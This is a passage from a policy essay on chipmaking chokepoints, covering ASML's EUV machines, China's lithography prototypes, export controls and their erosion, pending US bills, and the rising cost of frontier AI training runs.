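TSMC depends in turn on ASML's machines, which project a pattern from a mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The narrowest lines a machine can print in one exposure are about k₁λ/NA wide, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 for closely spaced lines. If k₁ is 0.3, an immersion DUV machine (wavelength 193 nanometres, NA 1.35) can print lines about 43 nanometres wide, and a standard EUV machine (wavelength 13.5 nanometres, NA 0.33) can print lines about 12 nanometres wide.

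Almost every material, including air and glass, absorbs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The light is also hard to produce. According to Hardwareluxx's *China präsentiert EUV-Laser-Prototyp*, a generator sends 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through the vacuum, and a laser hits each one twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet into a disc, and the second turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. A large curved mirror collects part of this light and directs it into the rest of the machine.

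Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light, so ten reflections leave 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent. Small flaws compound across the mirrors, so if each reflected 65 per cent, only 1.3 per cent would be left and every exposure would take about twice as long. The collector mirror that Zeiss developed for the newest machines is a metre across, with a surface roughness of at most 20 picometres. If it were as wide as the Earth, its bumps would be at most about a quarter of a millimetre high.

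The power of the light source largely determines how fast the machine works. ASML's recent models have 600-watt sources and process about 220 wafers an hour, according to Jacobs in *ASML pushes EUV power to 1,000 watts*. ASML has reached 1,000 watts in a laboratory and hopes to process 330 wafers an hour at that power by about 2030. The more powerful source uses a third laser pulse and a new droplet generator, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*. The additional droplets make more debris, so the machine needs a new debris collector. ASML also has to improve the mirrors and the stages that move the wafers, and other companies have to supply new light-sensitive coatings.

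### Why nobody has copied it

An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. A competitor could not buy from some of the most important ones, so it would have to reproduce their work as well as ASML's own. Zeiss's EUV optics come from a subsidiary that works only with ASML, which owns 24.9 per cent of it. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, which made its light sources.

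It would also need a chipmaker willing to test early machines that don't yet work well. ASML spent well over a decade on expensive development before its EUV machines were commercially useful, and Low and colleagues argue that it could afford this only because TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in it. Engineers at TSMC and ASML worked so closely that the TSMC director responsible for EUV called them "one team". They had to learn, for instance, whether a fault on a wafer came from the lithography machine or from one of the hundreds of other process steps. Much of what they learned is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and can't fully write down. Canon and Nikon failed to commercialize EUV despite their long experience in lithography.

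A factory also needs an EUV machine that runs reliably. Tin debris can contaminate the optics, and a powerful light source is of little use if operators have to stop it repeatedly for cleaning. Buyers still depend on ASML after the sale, because an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs extensive installation, calibration and service (Liu, 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*). Partly for this reason, some in the industry ridiculed the US commerce secretary's reported worry in June 2026 that EUV technology might have reached China. ASML denied shipping any there.

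The American start-ups xLight and Substrate are developing other light sources, and either company could eventually weaken ASML's position. But the US government would have at least as much control over their products as it has over ASML's.

### China's EUV prototypes

Daily Sabah's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation from that December, reports that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. The prototype was completed in early 2025 and took up nearly a whole factory floor. It produced EUV light but had not made any working chips. Former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered the company's machines, using some parts from old ones. Two people with knowledge of the project said this would have been nearly impossible without those engineers, and that the prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely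 because the team could not get optics like Zeiss's. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. In the summer of 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* still listed a first exposed wafer as a milestone to watch for.

A working chip is a long way from commercial production. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines came out 18 years later, in 2019. Counting from 2025, the same gap would put China's first commercial EUV chips in 2043. Low and colleagues estimate 2037 to 2039, using shorter gaps of 12 and 14 years from ASML's history. UBS thinks Chinese EUV is about where ASML was in 2004, according to TrendForce (2026). On ASML's timetable, that would mean commercial chips around 2041.

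All of these dates assume that China will develop at ASML's pace. It could be faster, because it knows which approaches worked. For example, it can skip xenon, which ASML tried as the fuel for its light source before switching to tin. A state fund with $48 billion to invest has also made lithography a priority. But Chinese factories have preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them, so domestic toolmakers have learned little from real production. Chinese companies also make less than 1 per cent of the light-sensitive coatings for the more advanced kinds of DUV, and have barely begun work on those for EUV. China will probably take less time than ASML did, but to reach commercial production in 2030 it would have to do in five years what took ASML eighteen.

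The most publicized recent advance is a prototype EUV light source that the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex presented in October 2026, with a claimed output of just over 15 watts and 90 per cent Chinese components. It was not switched on at the presentation, and nobody has independently confirmed the output, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Langdao Silex probably measured the power at the plasma, while ASML measures it after the collector has lost some of the light. ASML's sources were in the 250-watt class in 2018 and 2019, when EUV entered commercial use. Langdao Silex's claimed power is one-fortieth of ASML's current 600 watts, so even a machine otherwise as good as ASML's would expose only five or six wafers an hour with this source.

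The prototype uses a 1,000-watt laser, so about 1.5 per cent of the laser's power comes out as EUV light. At that efficiency, producing 600 watts of EUV light would take a 40-kilowatt laser, even if none of the light were lost on the way. Other Chinese groups report better results. A team led by Lin Nan, a former ASML engineer, has reached an efficiency of 3.42 per cent, but a commercial source needs about 5.5 per cent. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has produced around 100 watts by a different method. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One South Korean professor suggested that the announcements might be partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

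China has also built Xizhi, a machine that draws circuits on the wafer with an electron beam, without a mask. According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, it has to draw them point by point, which is far too slow for mass production.

### Chinese DUV machines

China is much closer to making its own immersion DUV machines. The state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna has started production and plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. ASML shipped 131 in 2025. By one estimate, Chinese factories already have at least 340 DUV machines, so Aishengna's 25 would add about 7 per cent if it meets both targets.

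The new machine reportedly prints features for 28-nanometre chips in a single exposure. The *Financial Times* compared an earlier version with a model that ASML introduced in 2008. Many critical parts still come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware blames their late delivery for the low output in 2026. Aishengna has published no figures for speed or alignment. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that a factory needs to know both, along with yield and reliability over thousands of wafers.

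Chinese companies have done better in other kinds of equipment than in lithography. In 2025 domestic machines made up more than 40 per cent of Chinese purchases of both etching and thin-film deposition equipment, and 25 per cent of purchases of measurement equipment. Their share in lithography was 18 per cent, mostly machines for older chips and packaging. Khan's 2019 judgement that lithography was a key constraint on China has held up well.

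### Advanced chips without EUV

SMIC makes advanced chips with DUV by multi-patterning, which means exposing the same layer several times. The term "7-nanometre" now refers to a generation of chips rather than a measurement, and the finest lines in such a chip are about 20 nanometres wide. An immersion DUV machine can't print lines that fine in one exposure, but a factory can divide the pattern between two masks and print the second set of lines in the gaps left by the first.

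A chipmaker can also print guide lines, coat their sides with a thin film and then remove the guides, which leaves two thin lines for each thick one. Repeating the process gives four, a technique called self-aligned quadruple patterning. The Chinese equipment maker SiCarrier patented a version in late 2023 that is meant to reach 5-nanometre-class performance, according to TrendForce (2025). TSMC had already used immersion DUV for its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and SMIC was selling chips of that generation by 2022.

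The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the method takes one and a half to two times as many hours on immersion machines per wafer as TSMC needs. It reports that a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that about a dozen of its layers need two to four exposures. Four exposures for each of those layers would add 36 steps to the 80, an increase of about 45 per cent. The institute's estimate is probably higher because simpler machines do many of the 80 steps, so the extra exposures make up a larger share of the work on immersion machines.

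Each additional exposure also has to line up with the previous ones, and mistakes reduce the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Published yield estimates vary widely.

| Source | What it describes | Yield | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Enterprise Institute | SMIC's 5-nanometre process | As low as 20% | 40–50% over TSMC's equivalent |
| TrendForce, citing Wccftech | SMIC's 5-nanometre wafers | As low as 33% | Up to 50% over TSMC's equivalent |
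| Hindustan Times, citing industry insiders | Advanced chips made with older lithography machines | About 40%, against a usual 80% | Not given |

These figures could all be true. The first two are low-end figures for a 5-nanometre process, and the third is a rough average for advanced chips made with older machines. Yield also depends on the size of the chip. In the simplest model, it is e⁻ᴬᴰ, where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A process that yields 40 per cent on a six-square-centimetre AI chip would yield 86 per cent on a one-square-centimetre phone chip, so it is hard to compare two yields without knowing which chip each one is for.

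TrendForce's cost figure is per wafer, and the think tank's probably is too, because a yield of 20 per cent would raise the cost of a working chip by far more than half. If a wafer costs 50 per cent more, each working chip costs three times as much when the yield is 40 per cent instead of 80, and six times as much when it is 20. At a yield of 40 per cent, each working chip also takes three to four times as many hours on immersion machines. That may matter more to China than the money, because it can't freely buy more machines.

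It is unclear how much further SMIC can advance. David Dai of the broker Bernstein says that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their current machines. HotHardware notes that SMIC spaces transistor gates more closely than Intel does in its 18A process, though SMIC's chips lack the other advantages of newer processes. TSMC has meanwhile moved on to 2-nanometre chips.

Multi-patterning lets SMIC make advanced chips without EUV machines, but the company still depends on ASML, which made most of SMIC's immersion machines. These machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, and ASML staff often do it.

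### Rare earths and the reverse dependence

The chip industry outside China depends on the country for rare earths, a group of metals with useful magnetic and optical properties. China mines roughly 70 per cent of the world's supply and refines about 90 per cent. Chipmaking uses small amounts for many purposes, such as the magnets in the motors that position wafers, some lasers, and the cerium oxide used for polishing. In October 2025, China announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export products containing even small amounts of its rare earths, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips. In November, after a trade agreement with the United States, it suspended the rules for a year.

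China has a strong position in rare earths, but other countries could replace its supply more easily than China could replace ASML. Rare-earth ores exist in many countries and the refining methods are well known, though refining is polluting and not very profitable. Replacing China's supply would still take years. After China restricted shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan financed the Australian producer Lynas, but a decade later Japan still got more than half of its rare earths from China.

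A chipmaker can also keep a large reserve of magnets or polishing powder because it needs so little of them, whereas an EUV machine in storage would still need ASML's engineers to install and run it. China can do the most damage by cutting off supplies suddenly, before its customers have built up reserves. But each interruption gives customers another reason to pay for a different supplier, which is the same problem CSET saw in 2020 with an American chip embargo.

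## Did export controls wear out the chokepoints they used?

Export controls helped wear out some of the chokepoints they used. Nobody has exported an EUV machine to China since 2019, and no Chinese company has yet made working chips with one of its own. But Chinese chip factories now buy more than a quarter of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, and in 2026 the Chinese government held back imports of American AI chips that the US government was willing to let companies sell. Export controls are only part of the reason, because China had set targets for replacing foreign chipmaking machines before the current controls began in 2018.

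### Why using a chokepoint can weaken it

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the standard account of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect where others have already connected. Most international banks, for example, send payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging company in Belgium. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut a rival off from it. Farrell and Newman expected targets, and states that feared becoming targets, to look for ways around the hub.

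A rival to SWIFT is of little use until foreign banks join it, but a Chinese EUV machine would be very useful to China even if no other country bought one. China therefore has more to gain from building its own chip equipment than its own bank messaging system, although the engineering is much harder. The Soviet Union, an earlier target of technology denial, had a separate industrial system, as Wilse-Samson points out in *High Technology Competition*, but Chinese supply chains are bound up with American industry. Suppliers lose sales when they stop dealing with China, and Chinese buyers can stock up before each new restriction takes effect.

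The objection that use wears out a chokepoint depends on how factories decide which machines to buy. Suppose Chinese machines would cost a factory S more than foreign ones over their lifetime, counting price, lower yields and lost time. The factory puts the probability of losing its foreign supplier at p, and would lose L if that happened. Buying Chinese makes sense when pL is greater than S. If a cut-off would cost $1 billion and Chinese machines cost an extra $100 million, the factory should switch once it puts the risk above 10 per cent.

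Export controls push buyers to replace foreign suppliers, even for machines that are still on sale. The Chinese memory maker YMTC began replacing its American suppliers in 2019, before any significant American controls applied to it, and had more than 800 people working on the effort full time. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen attributes the effort to fear of future controls.

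Controls can also raise S by denying Chinese toolmakers foreign parts and expertise. Where no Chinese machine exists, as with EUV, Chinese chipmakers worried about their supply have nothing to switch to, and their government can do no more than fund research. Chinese suppliers should therefore gain ground fastest where their machines were already nearly good enough, even if the controls were stricter elsewhere.

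### The record since 2018

For years the United States let China buy older chipmaking equipment but not the newest, so Chinese factories could advance as long as they stayed behind. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that being a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". Most of the dates below come from Allen's CSIS paper and McGuire's 2025 congressional testimony, *Protecting the Foundation*.

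| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Washington restricts chip sales to the telecoms company ZTE and equipment sales to the memory maker Fujian Jinhua |
| July 2019 | The Dutch government, at American urging, cancels a licence to export EUV equipment to SMIC |
| December 2020 | Washington bars SMIC from buying American equipment that only advanced chipmaking needs |
| October 2022 | Washington restricts sales of AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to all of China, and stops Americans from servicing advanced Chinese factories |
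| 2023 | Washington tightens its rules, and the Netherlands restricts the best DUV machines |
| December 2024 | Washington extends its equipment rules to foreign-made machines, but exempts 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China |

The October 2022 rules left China with few ways to get advanced chips from abroad, as Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) note. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Washington then updated its controls every year until December 2024, when the updates stopped. The next major decision, on the H200 chip, loosened the controls.

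The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. US officials considered each sale separately, and the chips had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25 per cent tariff on them. CBS News reports in *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2 per cent of its revenue. On 17 November Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that Nvidia had also asked to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never agreed.

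Beijing may have been the bigger obstacle by then. Around 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, three bills that would tighten the controls were about to be added to the annual defence bill, but none was yet law. Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to add them. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. But the White House could still ask for changes, and in 2025 it backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove an earlier chip bill.

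The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The administration already refuses those sales, so the ban would change little at first, but the president could no longer reverse the policy alone. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring.

The MATCH Act, which covers equipment, would change the most. The version introduced in April would ban sales of immersion DUV machines anywhere in China. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the bill also names five companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT) and covers all their factories and affiliates. Officials now have to assess subsidiaries one at a time, so a company can keep creating new ones that are not yet listed.

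The Netherlands and Japan would have a fixed period to adopt equivalent rules before the United States applied its own to their companies. The April version allowed 150 days, while a Hindustan Times article from December gives eight months. Congress has also softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so ASML would now need American permission to service them.

The Dutch government strongly objects to the bill. Its trade minister said, "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," the town where ASML has its headquarters. The European Commission has also called for Congress to drop the bill. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had denounced the plan to put the three measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains.

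The bills had stalled in Congress for more than a year. They gained support after a November scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, not because of new evidence about lithography. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped to supply restricted chips to China.

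### How far behind are Chinese chips?

The effect of the EUV ban is easier to establish than that of any other control, because the Dutch government had already licensed an export to SMIC before it changed its mind. Without the ban, SMIC would almost certainly have had EUV equipment years ago. SMIC might have taken a long time to use the equipment well, but ASML's engineers would have helped.

McGuire estimates that Chinese processor manufacturing was two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind in late 2025, or five if one counts only the processes China can run without a shortage of capacity. He worked on technology controls at the White House and the State Department, so he was partly judging his own policy. But his claim that the lag grew by one generation in six years is modest, and it fits SMIC's continued difficulty in making chips more advanced than 7 nanometres in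 large numbers.

The gap in finished AI chips is wider. McGuire estimates that China's best chip had 20 per cent of the processing power of the best American chip in late 2025, and projects 4 per cent by the end of 2027 from the two companies' published plans. Huawei has since moved its Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. This doesn't affect the projection for the end of 2027, because the chip was already due by then and its successor is still due in 2028.

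The 4 per cent figure probably exaggerates the effect of the controls. If the computing power of Huawei's best chip only doubled over those two years, that of Nvidia's would have to increase tenfold for the ratio to fall that far. Some of that increase would come from putting more silicon in each package and supplying it with more electricity, neither of which depends much on how finely a factory can print. Huawei does something similar by linking its chips in clusters of up to 100,000. Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan thinks Huawei's packaging and networks are narrowing the gap with Nvidia, according to Inc. Russia.

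But clusters need many chips, and estimates of how many China can make conflict. In April, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) wrote in *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, that China's DUV machines could almost certainly print millions of high-end dies in 2026. A die is a single piece of processed silicon, and an AI chip may contain several. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) described Huawei in July as close to making millions of advanced AI chips. The April figure estimates what the machines could produce if everything else needed were available.

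Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, admitted that Chinese demand far exceeded supply and that AI chips, memory and optical modules were all very scarce, according to 田 in *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？*. Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent, blaming a shortage of components, and is sending only small quantities abroad. It would have no reason to do either if it had millions of spare AI chips, so lithography may no longer be its tightest constraint.

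On Voronoi's figures, which reflect both chip performance and sales volume, Nvidia shipped about 23 times as much AI computing capacity as Huawei in the last quarter of 2025. Huawei will find it hard to narrow that gap. At McGuire's 2025 performance ratio, a million Huawei chips would do the work of 200,000 of the best American ones. At his ratio for 2027, they would replace only 40,000, so Huawei would need to make five times as many chips to keep its relative position, even if Nvidia's unit sales did not grow.

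China's total computing power would still increase, though, so controls that keep it well behind the United States do not necessarily keep it below any particular level.

### The machines China bought in time

American officials have said since 2022 that they would review the controls every year, which gave Chinese factories a strong reason to buy foreign equipment early. According to McGuire, China bought between 15 and 20 immersion DUV machines a year from ASML in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024, which was 70 per cent of all the immersion DUV machines ASML sold. China's fleet of DUV machines of all kinds has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340 by one estimate.

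Other equipment followed the same pattern. Chinese companies spent $38 billion with the five largest foreign toolmakers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022, according to CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025). They bought some of this equipment faster than they could use it. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and the Dutch toolmaker ASM told investors that Chinese customers were still putting earlier purchases to use and would probably soon buy less. China's share of ASML's business did fall, from about 40 per cent of equipment sales in 2024 to 19 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. One would expect this after several years of early buying, and it doesn't show that Chinese factories had found a substitute.

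A stockpile of foreign machines weakens a chokepoint without removing it. SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips for years after the last foreign machine arrives, but it needs ASML's parts and engineers to keep the machines running. If the MATCH Act stopped all new sales, the planned 2027 output of the Chinese toolmaker Aishengna would replace less than a quarter of what ASML sold China in 2024. The number of machines in China would grow much more slowly, but a ban on sales alone would not reduce it.

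### Chinese tools in Chinese factories

Estimates of the share of equipment that Chinese chip factories buy from local suppliers differ widely. The broker Bernstein puts it at under a tenth in 2021 and over a quarter in 2026. For 2023, Allen's CSIS paper calculates 9.6 per cent, while McGuire gives 14 per cent. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a CSIS paper by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, gives 25 per cent for 2024 and 35 per cent for 2025.

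The share almost quadruples between Allen's figure for 2023 and theirs for 2025, but much of that increase could come from different definitions. Bernstein's estimates are safer for measuring the trend because they come from one firm. They imply that the share grew at a compound rate of at least 20 per cent a year. At that rate Chinese suppliers would have half the market by about 2030, but they have started with the machines easiest to copy.

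Chinese toolmakers have gained most in etching and thin-film deposition, and much less in lithography. Shivakumar and his co-authors think that even the gains in etching and deposition come mostly from older generations of chip. They mention that the toolmaker Naura reportedly supplies 60 per cent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines.

The purchasing rule predicts this pattern. A furnace is easier to replace than a scanner, and trying a new supplier is less risky on an older production line. In those cases, a local machine is worth buying as insurance even if it costs a little more or fails a little more often.

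### What would China have done anyway?

China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips is older than the controls. A 2006 national plan called for it. In September 2015, two and a half years before the ZTE restrictions, a government roadmap set dates for domestic lithography machines, with immersion DUV due before 2025 and EUV before 2030. Allen argues from documents like these that no change in American policy would persuade China to give up the goal.

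The roadmap also provides a rough test. If the controls had greatly accelerated Chinese lithography, one might expect China to have beaten the targets it set before the controls. Aishengna began producing immersion machines only in 2026, at least a year behind the roadmap. The test is weak, because governments often set optimistic targets and the delay might have been longer without the controls. But it does rule out the strongest version of the objection, that American pressure pushed China well ahead of its own schedule.

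China could easily have missed its roadmap target for local chipmaking equipment, even though Shivakumar and his CSIS co-authors say that the 35 per cent local share in 2025 exceeded a target of 30 per cent. The 30 per cent target that Allen quotes from the roadmap was for 14- to 20-nanometre production, whereas the 35 per cent covers all equipment, most of it for older chips.

Spending on research also rose quickly before the controls. Allen collected the research budgets of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers and found very high growth from 2015 onwards, with somewhat slower growth after 2021. He suggests that growth may have slowed because the 2022 rules made foreign help harder to get, or because factories were stockpiling imported machines and so bought fewer Chinese ones. He accepts that the data can't settle the matter. They also leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which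 may be among the biggest investors.

Chinese companies came to dominate solar panels and the machines for making them without American export controls pushing them to do so. Allen uses this to argue that the complexity of the equipment explains Chinese progress better than controls do. Solar equipment resembles simpler chip equipment, and Naura makes both.

Still, the controls probably did make Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips and tools. The government had urged them to do so for decades, but they had resisted because foreign products were better. Shivakumar and his co-authors argue that the risk of a cut-off brought these customers into line with the government's plans. Their weakest evidence is a 9.8 per cent fall in Chinese chip output in 2022, which they say came after the controls. The main rules came in October of that year, so most of the fall must have had another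 cause.

Huawei is a better example. After American restrictions cut it off from TSMC, it began financing Chinese lithography suppliers and coordinating their work, a role Bernstein analyst 林慶元 compares to a project manager's, according to 田. According to American Affairs, SMIC has come under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs by pushing ASML machines beyond their intended limits. ASML needed committed customers to develop EUV, and Chinese toolmakers had few before the controls. China's industrial policy would have provided subsidies anyway, but Huawei probably would not have taken on this work if it could still have ordered chips from Taiwan.

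After Washington relaxed its control on sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing held up imports and encouraged companies to avoid American chips. This suggests that the restrictions were not the only reason for buying Chinese chips. The earlier bans may have convinced Chinese officials that American supply was unreliable, in which case the damage outlasted the restriction. Or perhaps officials had always meant to favour Chinese chips as soon as those were good enough. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, Huawei's chairman, Xu, gave the first explanation when he said that Chinese chips are less powerful but their delivery is guaranteed. That explanation suits Huawei's interests.

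### The case for going further

Advocates of tighter controls start from the fact that China already wants to be self-sufficient. Michelle Nie, Autumn Dorsey and Janet Egan conclude in the CNAS article that new restrictions can delay self-sufficiency but can't create a goal that China has had for over a decade. They want a ban on all sales of immersion DUV machines to China and an end to servicing. Fedasiuk and Torres propose nearly the same, with rules based on what a machine can do instead of who buys it.

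McGuire would go much further and ban every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers. That would also cover most equipment for chips of 90 nanometres and below, including the older chips used in cars and household electronics. He says he also wants to limit China's growth in these older chips, which is a different aim from slowing its AI.

Their strongest argument is that American rules are stricter than allied ones. American companies may not service advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may. A congressional investigation cited by McGuire found that between 2022 and 2024 these two companies more than tripled their revenue from Chinese buyers that American firms could not supply. Much of the business American toolmakers lost went to competitors, who kept the same factories running.

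Critics reply that the toolmakers need Chinese revenue to pay for research. But ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts in July 2024 that the company plans around global demand for wafers and that it makes no difference which country produces them. If SMIC cannot buy a machine for advanced chips, TSMC or Samsung will eventually need one to serve the same customers. This argument is weaker for the MATCH Act, which would also affect older chips. Companies outside China are wary of building factories for older chips because they fear Chinese overcapacity, so ASML might not recover all of the lost sales.

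Buyers of older chips would also have a problem, because China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, according to the Hindustan Times article, and could not expand production without new DUV machines.

Servicing is a harder question. The CNAS paper predicts that China's immersion machines would deteriorate significantly within a year if ASML stopped maintaining them. A pseudonymous lithography specialist warns in the Hindustan Times article that the machines would then probably pass to Aishengna, which could take them apart and hire ASML's local staff. Both predictions could come true, in which case China would make fewer AI chips in the next few years but better lithography machines in the 2030s. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous or decisive before 2030 has good reason to accept that exchange, and much more reason than someone who expects a long competition.

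Allen argues that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. The history of DUV supports him, since China had years of warning and could legally buy most of what it wanted. But the EUV ban was also limited, covering only one kind of machine, and it has worked better than any other control. China had no second supplier of EUV machines and no stock of them when the ban began, whereas it could make 7-nanometre chips with immersion DUV machines and was free to buy hundreds of them.

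Even a complete ban would leave much unaddressed. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* accepts the security case for withholding the most advanced technology but argues that export restrictions alone are not enough.

### Which chokepoints eroded?

The EUV chokepoint is intact. The ban gave China a stronger reason to build its own machine, and the Shenzhen prototype is one result, but commercial production is unlikely before the 2030s. The immersion DUV chokepoint is partly worn out. ASML still makes almost all the new machines, but China's stockpile has left the Dutch and US governments with much less power to stop Chinese production quickly. Their remaining power comes mainly from control over servicing, and it will decline as Chinese engineers learn to maintain the machines themselves.

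The chokepoints in etching and deposition have weakened the most, at least for older chips. The United States also has a weaker position here than its allies. Chinese factories have been designing American equipment in particular out of their production lines, and industry sources told CSIS that some now ask foreign suppliers to keep US citizens out of their supply chains.

American toolmakers have moved production abroad too. In 2016 the Chinese sales of the three largest were worth 1.1 times all such equipment shipped to China from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, so at least two-thirds of the equipment they sold there came from factories in other countries. According to Allen's industry sources, companies did this at first to avoid rules that applied only to exports from American soil. The United States can still restrict exports from the foreign factories, because almost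 every tool contains chips made with American technology. But it has so far exempted the Netherlands and Japan, so it relies on their governments' consent to restrict the equipment that matters most.

AI chips are harder to classify. TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to have half of China's AI chip market in 2026, and Morgan Stanley forecasts 86 per cent by 2030. The US and Chinese governments both restrict that market, so these shares are weak evidence of which chips customers would choose freely. The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mostly for inference. Washington can therefore still slow Chinese training by withholding the best US chips. But it has lost much of the influence it might have gained from selling older ones, the policy CSET recommended in 2020.

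## Has frontier training kept getting more expensive?

Frontier training has kept getting more expensive, but the final training run has become a poor measure of the expense. The cost of the largest runs grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023. Since then, at least one leading model has probably needed a smaller final run than its predecessor, while OpenAI and Anthropic have tripled or quadrupled their computing bills every year. CSET's 2020 claim that computing for AI would become increasingly expensive therefore still holds for a leading developer's total spending, but less reliably for any one model.

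### The forecasts of 2018 and 2022

The growth rate that Dafoe quoted in 2018 came from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). *AI and compute* estimated how many operations it took to train well-known models, from the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The number of operations per model rose 300,000-fold over that period. The published version gives a doubling time of 3.4 months, while Dafoe gave 3.5. OpenAI thought the largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars. It expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought it could continue for several more years.

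Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. *AI and Compute*, a CSET report (Lohn and Musser, 2022), estimated when that would happen. It put the cost of a petaFLOPS-day, a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, at about $450 on TPUs rented from Google. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had needed about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, or $1.65 million at that price. If the 2018 trend continued, the largest model would need over a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021 and cost more than $450 million. The largest model would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than annual US GDP by June 2026.

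Cheaper chips would barely change those dates. If the price of computing halved every two years, the cost of the largest run would double every four months instead of every 3.4, and would pass American GDP eleven months later than it otherwise would. CSET also calculated that by December 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and perhaps already had. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date, which put it about eight months behind.

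The predicted break in the trend did occur. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The total increase is about 10,000-fold, whereas OpenAI's rate would have produced more than a million-fold increase. OpenAI correctly predicted that compute would keep growing but greatly overestimated how much, so its forecast also holds only in a modified form.

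Lohn and Musser's advice has held up less well than their arithmetic. They expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and advised policymakers to focus on attracting talented researchers rather than outspending rivals. But growth can remain very fast after a trend breaks. A fivefold increase each year is still massive, and a government that assumed scaling had ended in 2022 would have been unprepared for the next four years.

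### What a training run costs

Developers seldom publish their costs, so researchers have to estimate them. The most thorough attempt is *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which covers 45 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Each was among the ten models that had used the most training compute when it was released.

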